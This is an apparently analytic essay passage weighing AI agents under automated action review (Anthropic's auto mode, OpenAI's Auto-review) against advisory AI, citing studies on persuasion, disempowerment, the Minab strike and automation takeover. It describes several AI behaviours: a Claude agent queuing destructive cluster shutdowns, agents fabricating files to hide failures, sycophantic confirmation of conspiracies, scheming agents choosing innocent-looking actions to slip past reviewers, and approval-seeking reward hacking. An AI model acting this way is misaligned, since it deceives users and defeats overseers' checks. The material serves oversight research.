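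Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and lists manual approval as the mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. By that advice, nobody should leave the server clean-up to auto mode. Anthropic also concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

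OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on permissions. OpenAI says it works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default has no network access and lets it write only to the current project. Nobody reviews routine actions inside the sandbox. When Codex needs to go outside it, a second agent reviews the request in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this changes who reviews the request but does not give Codex more permissions.

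Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within its sandbox and asked to act outside it for the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these requests and refused seven. Codex found a safer route for four of the seven, so only three reached a person, compared with the 720 that would have under manual approval.

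Unlike Anthropic's check, OpenAI's reviewer usually receives the output of earlier commands. It can also look things up without changing anything, though OpenAI says it rarely does. A reviewer like this could open the backup folder before approving a deletion. But hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page might also reach the reviewer, which is why Anthropic withholds that material from its check.

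### What the companies say they have gained

Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people using auto mode submit about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). But Anthropic sells the product, and developers who were already more productive may have been quicker to turn it on. More pull requests also give colleagues more to review, so some of the attention saved on prompts may be needed later.

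Anthropic also makes a safety claim, based on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Flagged sessions also aren't typical. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, discussed in the section on whether people stop bad proposals, is a more direct comparison and also favours the automated check.

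The company also reports that in one long session at its own offices, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The check flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic also hired a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to see whether hostile instructions planted in material an agent reads could make it harm its user. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence for auto mode's check, because even without it attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. The results for Codex are better evidence that this kind of design helps. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review, although the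 sandbox may account for some of the difference.

### A check with the same blind spots

In auto mode, the agent and the check are both Claude models. If both had learned that old backups are clutter, the agent would be likely to delete backups that were still needed, and the check would approve the deletions.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that the agent and its reviewer have different jobs. An agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. Anthropic's 52 real cases also give some idea of how much shared blind spots matter. A Claude agent had proposed every one of those actions, and a Claude check still caught about 83 per cent. However, the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any mistake that nobody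 noticed.

Two models can also miss the same danger because neither has the necessary information. The common programming command "make clean" runs whatever clean-up steps a project's build file contains. In one project it might delete temporary files, and in another the source code. Wu and colleagues built 102 file-damage tasks that hide harm inside tools in this way, and 62.7 per cent of them ended in harm under auto mode. They used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the check, so this isn't the failure rate of the product Anthropic sells. But it suggests that using models from different developers is not enough when the check can't tell what a command will do.

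The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access and gives the check a short report of what changed. If the check rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper reduced the rate of harm on these tasks to 6.9 per cent when it replaced auto mode's check and used the same two models. It blocked only 2 per cent of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

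Trial runs have limits too. A tool may behave differently when it runs again after the trial, and any effect outside the isolated environment cannot be undone. On the server, a trial run would show that fourteen files had disappeared but not that one of them was the only copy.

### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose the assistant moves the old backups to a shared scratch folder on Monday, and on Thursday another session deletes everything there older than a day. Neither step looks alarming. Anthropic's current rules block clearing a shared scratch folder by age, but someone had to think of that rule in advance.

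Checks take some account of earlier steps. Auto mode's check receives previous commands from the session, and when a helper agent finishes its part of a job, the check reviews everything the helper did. OpenAI's reviewer caught 96.1 per cent of cases on a hard monitoring test, which counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it. That is a good result for runs with at least one suspicious step, but it is little evidence of how the reviewer would handle runs with none. Wu and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

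Keeping delegation within limits gets harder when several companies' agents deal with one another, because each company can see only part of what happens. Reid and colleagues warn that such interactions can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

Permission limits are more useful here than a check on each step. An assistant with no write access to the backup folder can't move the files on Monday, so Thursday's clean-up can't destroy them.

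### An agent with aims of its own

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is too eager to help, it makes an honest mistake, planted instructions hijack it, or it is misaligned. Anthropic tuned auto mode to the first two because it had real examples of them. In March 2026 it said it didn't see misaligned models pursuing their own goals in practice. It argues that blocking the action works whatever the cause, which is true when the action breaks a rule. An agent that forces its way into a database takes much the same action whether it is confused or scheming, so the same check can block it.

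But a scheming agent, unlike one making honest mistakes, has a reason to choose actions that don't look dangerous. It might make a request that looks innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. Trębacz and colleagues say explicitly that nobody should treat Auto-review as protection against scheming.

Tests with deliberate attacks come closer to this case. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to strengthen auto mode, whose miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic describes these attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. However, the test covered only attacks that researchers had prepared, and a capable misaligned agent might find others.

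Supporters of delegation can reply that the check was always meant to work alongside other safeguards. Developers can also monitor an agent's written reasoning, which might reveal a plan before any single action looks wrong. Reid and colleagues caution that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last, and readable reasoning could be one of them.

Permission limits don't depend much on why an agent acts. An account without permission to delete backups stops both ambitious and clumsy agents from deleting them, unless the agent finds a flaw in the system or persuades someone to give it more access. Limits can also fail when people set them up incorrectly, as when a faulty setup gave Claude internet access during Anthropic's evaluations.

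## The case that advice can do the same harm

Permission limits control what an AI can do itself, but not what people do because of what it tells them. If an AI falsely assures an engineer that an old backup is safe to delete, she can delete it with her own permissions.

A third position in this debate therefore puts less weight on who carries out an action and more on whether a person judges it independently, meaning that she has some way to discover the AI's mistakes without relying on the AI. For example, an engineer judges independently if she restores the backup to see what is in it, but not if she only asks the assistant whether it is sure, because she is still relying on the AI.

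### Plans too complex to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, made an early version of this argument in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky. According to LessWrong, the forum that hosted their exchange, he listed several ways a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent.

Karnofsky's tool had to explain its plan to the user, and Yudkowsky thought this step hid much of the difficulty. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. A far more capable system, asked to cure cancer, might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein, and its users might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as promised. They would have to reject the plan or take it on trust, and if they took it on trust, carrying it out themselves would not make it safer.

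Yudkowsky argued that a system could still do harm even if it were required to give plans that the user can understand. A system that aims to give the user accurate beliefs could succeed by making predictions that come true because she heard them. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair. His death makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost. A system that aims only for a good outcome might instead tell the user something false because believing it would lead her to do what the system considers best.

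Karnofsky answered that developers of ordinary software already handle this problem. Nobody could follow a printout of Google Maps' calculations, but its route map shows drivers the suggested route and roughly why it was chosen. Developers build interfaces like this and improve them by testing, which he thought was faster and safer than trying to prove on paper that a system was safe. Yudkowsky replied that more complex systems are harder to explain. The program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of seeing why it made its recommendations.

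Much of their disagreement depends on whether a plan is easier to check than to invent. One of Yudkowsky's own examples suggests that it sometimes is. Researchers took about thirty years to show that twenty moves are enough to solve any scrambled Rubik's Cube, but anyone can check a proposed solution by turning the cube. The engineer can also check the server clean-up plan by restoring a backup on a spare machine and inspecting it. A new drug or a five-year business strategy is much harder to check, because the only complete test is to try it. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing for plans whose results come late or can't be reversed, and for systems much more capable than their users.

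Yudkowsky allowed that tool AI "might be the right suggestion". He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely how much safety people gain by approving an AI's suggestions.

### Advice that is wrong or incomplete

Even advice that people can understand can mislead them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies of how people judge AI output. Some users took a fluent style or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

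These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when a wrong plan looks right. A recommendation such as "Delete 14 old backups; newer copies exist" reads the same whether or not the assistant checked for them. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own opinion, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Selective information can be harder to detect than a false statement, because everything the assistant says may be true. It could correctly report that the backup folder is large, that its files are two years old and that nobody has opened it since March. If it leaves out that one backup has no newer version, the engineer has to notice that something is missing. The omission might be accidental, but Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed their own failures, for example by fabricating files or quietly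 replacing a source they couldn't reach. An AI adviser could mislead people about its work in the same way.

Advice in the form of code is hard to separate from action. Suppose the assistant writes a clean-up script and an engineer schedules it to run every night. After that one decision, the script will delete files on hundreds of nights when she isn't watching. If she didn't read it closely, she has given the assistant much the same power as an agent with permission to delete files. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts also rely too heavily on AI, especially slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced developer works in an unfamiliar programming language. Developers also have the most reason to ask for help in that situation.

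### How persuasive AI is

An adviser can also change what a person wants to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

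The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

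The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can produce. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. This suggests a slower, briefer adviser would have less influence, although it could still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

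Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. This weakens the case for relying on readers of AI advice to filter out errors. However, people might be more careful with claims about their own work than about national policy.

In another experiment, the AI also changed what people did with money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

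These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The fading matters a lot for elections and long campaigns, but it would be little help to the engineer, because a bad recommendation only has to convince her until she deletes the backup.

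An AI may not need to change someone's mind to get them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Similarly, an engineer who already wants to clear the disk may need only a little encouragement.

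In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people, which ordinary assistants are not told to do. The participants were also paid to talk to it, and signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus is a minor action. The results are therefore better evidence of what a misaligned adviser could do than of what current assistants usually do.

### What users let Claude decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead, examining 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, Claude's developer. The team looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave a user with false beliefs, let the AI make a moral judgement for them, or lead them to hand over actions that ought to reflect their own values.

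One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of the second model's grades were within one level of human grades. That is reasonable for finding broad patterns, but the exact rates may be inaccurate.

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. The most common mechanism was flattery and agreement, and users often asked Claude to confirm what they already believed. Claude rarely invented facts outright. In some conversations, it repeatedly confirmed users' belief that they were victims of elaborate conspiracies.

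The researchers also found cases where harm seemed to have occurred. In about one conversation in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. In about one in 5,600, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it. One summary of these conversations includes the phrase "it wasn't me". Claude could not send those messages itself, so it was already limited to advice, and that limit did not prevent the harm.

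These rates probably underestimate actual harm, because Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations and would miss anyone who regretted following Claude's advice but never came back to say so. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software, so an engineer asking about disk space is at relatively low risk of this kind of harm.

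Even a low rate can affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the December rate would imply about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Human advisers also give bad advice, but they tend to make different mistakes from one another. If an AI model wrongly describes a certain type of backup as safe to delete, it may repeat that mistake to everyone who asks. If 10,000 companies received this advice and engineers at 70 per cent of them caught the mistake, the other 3,000 would still lose their backups.

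Autonomous agents built on the same model would also share its mistakes, and they might act on them much faster. Advice has an advantage here because some companies will follow it before others, and an early victim may be able to warn the rest.

### When training rewards easy approval

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's approvals could also make future advice worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents by signals such as how often users disapprove. If they count approval as success, the following loop could develop:

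1. People review many proposals, become tired and stop examining them closely.
2. They approve proposals that are confident, simple and easy to skim.
3. Training treats those approvals as evidence that the proposals were good.
4. The next model produces more proposals of this kind, which makes careful review less likely still.

Suppose an assistant can describe the same clean-up in two ways. Engineers approve "Delete 14 old files to free 80 gigabytes" 95 times out of 100, but they approve "Delete 14 old files, one of which may be the only copy of some customer records" only 40 times out of 100. If training rewards approval, it favours the first description, although the second is much more useful to the engineer. An alert engineer might reject the first description as too vague, but a tired one would be more likely to approve it, which would reinforce the assistant's tendency to leave out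 the risk.

This result is a form of reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. It can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no hidden goal. The loop could affect advisers as well as agents, since users can approve advice by accepting it or giving it a thumbs-up. Scientist AI's designers hope to avoid the problem by never rewarding their Predictor for how people respond.

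Researchers have not yet measured the whole loop this argument describes, but there is some evidence for parts of it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with at least moderate disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users showed signs of regretting an action received a lower share, so feedback can also discourage harm when people notice it.

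The same researchers tested whether a typical preference model, which scores possible answers during training, would encourage disempowering behavior. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it, generated several answers to each, and selected those the preference model scored highest. Selecting answers this way neither reduced disempowering answers nor increased them substantially. The result is mild evidence against a strong feedback loop, but the test covered only one preference model and didn't involve tired people approving actions.

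Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI models in place of human feedback. They worry that this removes a source of human correction, but it could also weaken the loop by reducing tired approvers' influence. A direct test of the loop would be to train two copies of a model, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from tired ones, and compare how clearly each discloses risks. The section on choosing task by task covers the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose.

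### The strike on the school in Minab

Military targeting is a severe test of whether human control over the final action is enough. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, according to the Associated Press (2026). A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, though other counts differ.

The US military was using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other information into a single picture of the battlefield. Maven could also propose which unit should strike a target, and how. In the terms used for the server, it automated work up to and including selecting an action.

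The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and that satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target in the records it passed to US Central Command, which was running the war. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that others missed the analyst's note and that the relevant computer systems were not connected.

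Reports disagree about how much the AI contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target (cited in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), and that Pentagon investigators listed excessive reliance on Maven as a contributing cause, along with bad intelligence and outdated images (cited in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). In March, Semafor's sources had blamed people (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

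Claude's role is even less clear. Futurism, citing The New York Times' sources, reports that Claude worked with Maven to identify places of interest to intelligence officers. The Decoder describes Claude as embedded in Maven and says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report establishes whether Claude helped select the school. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

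The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision, though this is his opinion, not an official finding. If he is right, and if Maven did recommend the school, then Maven was providing ordinary decision support, and leaving the decision to a person did not prevent the deaths.

The Minab case doesn't show that delegating the decision to an AI would have been just as safe, or that the AI made things worse. Officers working without it could have used the same outdated record and chosen the same target. An AI that repeats a false record is mistaken rather than misaligned, so the case is weak evidence about systems with aims of their own.

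The case supports the narrower claim that human approval offers little protection if the person and the machine depend on the same false information. Semafor reports that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. To notice the error, they would have needed to compare recent satellite images with older ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

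Speed may have made independent checks harder. Semafor says Maven can reduce hours or days of planning to minutes. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and the military may have prepared some targets beforehand. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the strike on the school came about an hour after the bombing began.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An automated check might help if it examines recent images, which could show a sports field missing from the target record, but it will repeat the mistake if it relies only on that record.

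### What an adviser cannot do

Advice is still more limited than action, because an AI that can only advise cannot act while nobody is reading. If the assistant decides at three in the morning that all the old backups are clutter, nothing happens until the engineer arrives and reads its recommendation. An agent with permission to delete could remove them without waiting for her. The nightly script is an exception, but someone had to install it, and it can't devise a new plan when something blocks it.

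An adviser needs a person's cooperation at each step. To get the malicious package from Anthropic's evaluations into the public code library, an adviser would have had to persuade someone to upload it. If the first attempt failed, the adviser could not have suggested another until someone reported the failure.

The protection grows with the number of steps in a harmful plan, provided that people judge each step independently. If people have a 50 per cent chance of going along with each step of a six-step plan, the chance that they complete all six is under 2 per cent. If they go along 95 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 74 per cent. The decisions may also not be independent, because someone who believes a false explanation at the first step is likely to believe it at the second.

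A harmful plan is also harder to hide when it needs people's cooperation. An engineer who ran the deletion commands herself can tell her colleagues where they came from.

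## Can people take over when the AI fails?

An engineer who runs the deletion commands herself may also be better prepared when the assistant is out of service and the disk is filling up. Supporters of advisory AI expect that someone who still does part of a job can do the rest when necessary. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this idea mostly by letting people work with an automated system, taking it away, and measuring how well they manage alone. The results give some support to keeping people involved, but they are less certain than their best-known summary suggests. They also suggest that automation becomes dangerous at a different point from the one usually given.

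### Losing the system in the middle of a job

Endsley and Kiris, whose 1995 scheme separates decision support from the "consensual" mode, ran one of the early experiments on this. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, and different groups had different amounts of control. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide alone. They took longer to decide after the failure, and the slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that participants had shifted from actively working things out to passively taking in the system's output.

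*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the group whose system acted with the person's consent lost the most. This consensual mode lies in the middle of the scale, between decision support and full automation, yet researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that a medium degree of automation is safest.

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA, the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) divides out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity into three problems: people may fail to notice that something is wrong, fail to understand what is wrong, or no longer have the skill to do the work. He links the failure of understanding to the "generation effect", the finding that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they were given. An engineer who picked out the log files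 herself last week will probably remember which program was writing them, but she may not if she only approved a list.

### Pooling 18 experiments

Human-factors researchers expect more automation to help people more while it works and hurt them more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works, but leave them in more trouble when it makes an error.

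Three of these researchers and a colleague had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured very different things, from the seconds people took to identify a fault to the number of correct decisions, and few reported how large their effects were. The researchers therefore combined rankings rather than the measurements themselves.

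For each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated. They then ranked the same systems by how well people performed, giving two systems the same rank if the experiment had found no statistically significant difference between them. Kendall's tau (τ) measures how far the two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ √(all pairs × pairs not tied on performance)

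Suppose an experiment compares an assistant that diagnoses, one that also recommends, and one that also acts. If users of the first two cope equally well after a breakdown, and users of the third cope worse, then one of the three pairs is tied, and in the other two performance is worse with more automation. Tau is −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or −0.82. It would be −1 if performance fell at every step, +1 if it rose at every step, and 0 if there was no consistent direction.

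The researchers averaged these values across experiments:

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 |

All four results fit the lumberjack effect, but the benefit is better established than the harm. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that performance got worse with more automation, three found practically no relationship, and one found a slight improvement. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of .03 for breakdowns. A two-tailed test, which also allows for the possibility that more automation helps people recover,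 would give about .06, just above the usual cut-off of .05.

The correlations measure how consistently the results go in the same direction but not how much worse people became, since a two-second delay and a two-minute delay count the same if both are significant. Averaging over a whole scale can also hide a drop in performance that appears at only one step. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people recovered less well when the machine had been implementing the actions, but the experiment's correlation in the meta-analysis was nearly zero because recovery did not get steadily worse from the bottom of the scale to the top.

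The figure for situation awareness has another weakness. Some experiments measured awareness directly, for example by stopping the task and asking people about the state of the system. Where an experiment did not do this, the researchers could count errors such as following the machine's wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness. Part of the −.29 may therefore reflect automation bias, which can have causes other than poor awareness.

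### Recommending is not where the cost appeared

The researchers next looked for the point at which more automation seriously worsens performance after a breakdown. They suspected it was the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action, the second and third of the four stages of automation. Among experiments that compared systems on both sides of that boundary, the correlation between degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −.90, far stronger than the overall −.34. They concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing actions and carrying them out.

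This would be a problem for advisory AI. An assistant that recommends deletions already exceeds the limit, so the engineer would need one that explained why the disk was full and left her to decide what to do. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke raise a related worry about AI advice in general. They argue that it often automates a person's decision when its designers only meant to support it, and that this can turn the person into a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less.

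But the −.90 rests on two experiments. Six of the 18 crossed the line, and only two of those measured what happened after a breakdown. Three researchers in Berlin, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both experiments on the same simulator, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Such overlap is common in a small field and isn't a sign of anything improper, but it means the figure has not been independently confirmed. A bigger problem is that neither experiment found that recommending actions made people worse at taking over.

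In the first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to manage the air supply of a simulated space capsule. When a part failed (a leaking valve, for example), the student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and keep the oxygen and other readings steady by hand for the minute the repair took. Meanwhile, they also had to log carbon dioxide levels and answer a signal that appeared about twice a minute.

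The experiment had five 40-minute blocks. One group worked manually throughout. The other three groups worked manually in the first block, had an automated aid for the next three, and worked without it in the last. The simplest aid diagnosed the fault. The second also listed the necessary actions, which the student then carried out. The third diagnosed the fault, listed the actions and, once the student confirmed them, carried them out itself. The second aid was therefore decision support that included recommendations, and the third was an approval gate.

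While the aids worked, the approval gate gave the best results. Students using it identified faults in about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 for the other two aids, although all three supplied the same diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students accepted the diagnosis more readily. The oxygen level was also out of range for less time with the approval gate, as one would expect when a machine controls it.

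In the last block, students who had used either of the first two aids controlled the oxygen considerably better than they had at the start, because they had practised. Students who had used the approval gate did slightly worse than at the start. Manzey and colleagues pooled the first two groups to compare them with the third, and they call the evidence weak. No group became worse at diagnosing faults.

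Students who had received recommendations recovered about as well as those who had received only a diagnosis, but recovery was worse when the machine had carried out the actions itself. The worked example of Kendall's tau shows this pattern, and the experiment contributed a value of −0.82 to the meta-analysis.

The second experiment, from 2011, compared the diagnosing aid with the approval gate and left out the recommending aid. Its 32 students each worked one session by day and another at night, after more than twenty hours awake. Students used to the approval gate had much more trouble working alone at night than by day, but students used to the diagnosing aid did not. Because the experiment compared only two systems, any significant difference would produce a correlation of exactly +1 or −1, and the meta-analysis recorded −1.

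The average of these two values is the −.90 that seemed to count against recommendations. Both experiments and the detail about Endsley and Kiris's consensual group are really evidence about approval gates. Together they suggest that decision support, in which a person carries out the work, prepares people for a breakdown better than an approval gate does. They don't show that an assistant should stop at the diagnosis.

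How much this helps the engineer depends on what "carrying out" involves. In the space capsule, students needed skill to watch how the oxygen level responded and adjust it, and they visibly improved with an hour or two of practice. Deleting a file takes one command, and pasting it gives the engineer no practice at the hard part, which is knowing what the company can safely lose. She would get more from restoring a service or moving a database by hand, because she has to respond to what happens at each step.

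### Other tests of the last step

Few experiments isolate the step from recommending an action to carrying it out, and their results don't all agree. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others that used essentially the same simulated task as theirs. It compared an aid that recommended actions for the operator to carry out with one that carried them out itself unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed time. When the aids failed completely, people who had worked with the second aid did better.

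This seems to be because the people whose aid did more used the waiting time to check the diagnosis, and so understood the situation themselves. If so, the result depended on how much they checked, and the aid that did more happened to give them a better opportunity to do so. But the comparison wasn't fair, because the fixed wait relieved one group of time pressure, and people also improved a good deal with practice during the experiment. The experiment does at least show that a person can stay informed about a machine's work if they are given time to check it and use that time.

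*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), a study of simulated weapon release, is sometimes cited as direct evidence that people should keep control of the final action. Twelve pilots with an average of 1,183 flying hours had three jobs in a flight simulator: following a set path, correcting any lights and gauges that went out of range, and dealing with targets on the ground. Automation helped only with the targets. In one condition, the pilot did everything. In another, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot checked its choice before releasing the weapon. In the third, the computer also released the weapon.

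Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster when they controlled the weapon release than when the computer did all the targeting. This is a little surprising, since they had more to do. Hancock points out that people still have to monitor a fully automated task, and they are poor at monitoring. He also expected that being responsible for a weapon without controlling it would add to the pilots' mental load. He concludes that pilots should keep control of the release.

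That is evidence about alertness, though, and only weak evidence about takeover. The computer did choose the wrong weapon for the last target of each automated trial, but Hancock included this error to make sure pilots kept watching. When the targeting was fully automated, the only thing he recorded about the error was the pilots' answer when he asked how many targets the system had correctly destroyed. No pilot had to take over the targeting after a failure. The trials also lasted only four to six minutes each, so boredom had little time to build up.

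### Do experienced operators behave like students?

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had learned the task a few hours or days earlier. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four experiments that used other participants and found that the pattern did not hold. More automation helped airline pilots while it was working, but made military personnel worse at routing drones. In the other two experiments, with other military personnel and air traffic controllers, it made no significant difference to normal performance. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relationship with degree of automation.

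One null result is weak evidence that professionals are immune. Still, it is the only result of its kind in the 2014 meta-analysis, and Jamieson and Skraaning complain that the paper did not warn designers about applying its conclusions to complex workplaces.

They also doubt that a real workplace has a single degree of automation to measure. They quote a report for the US aviation regulator which found that several airlines had given their pilots a fixed scale of automation levels and later abandoned it. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer on and off in different combinations, and these combinations don't form a scale from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. A company with one assistant watching its server, another writing code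 and a third answering customers would have a similar difficulty.

Jamieson and Skraaning then published an experiment with professionals, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked in a simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. A computer system helped them follow operating procedures, at four degrees of automation from manual upwards. In the scenarios, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief valves, and one stuck open. Later disturbances brought the relief system back into use, and the crew had to close a second valve to shut off the faulty line before the plant lost too much coolant.

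More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault or reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the evidence for the effect did not carry over to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect at all. Their main objection was that the valve had failed while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose an automated system they rely on or get a wrong answer from it. The crew still had a working system when the valve stuck, and a better system might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with.

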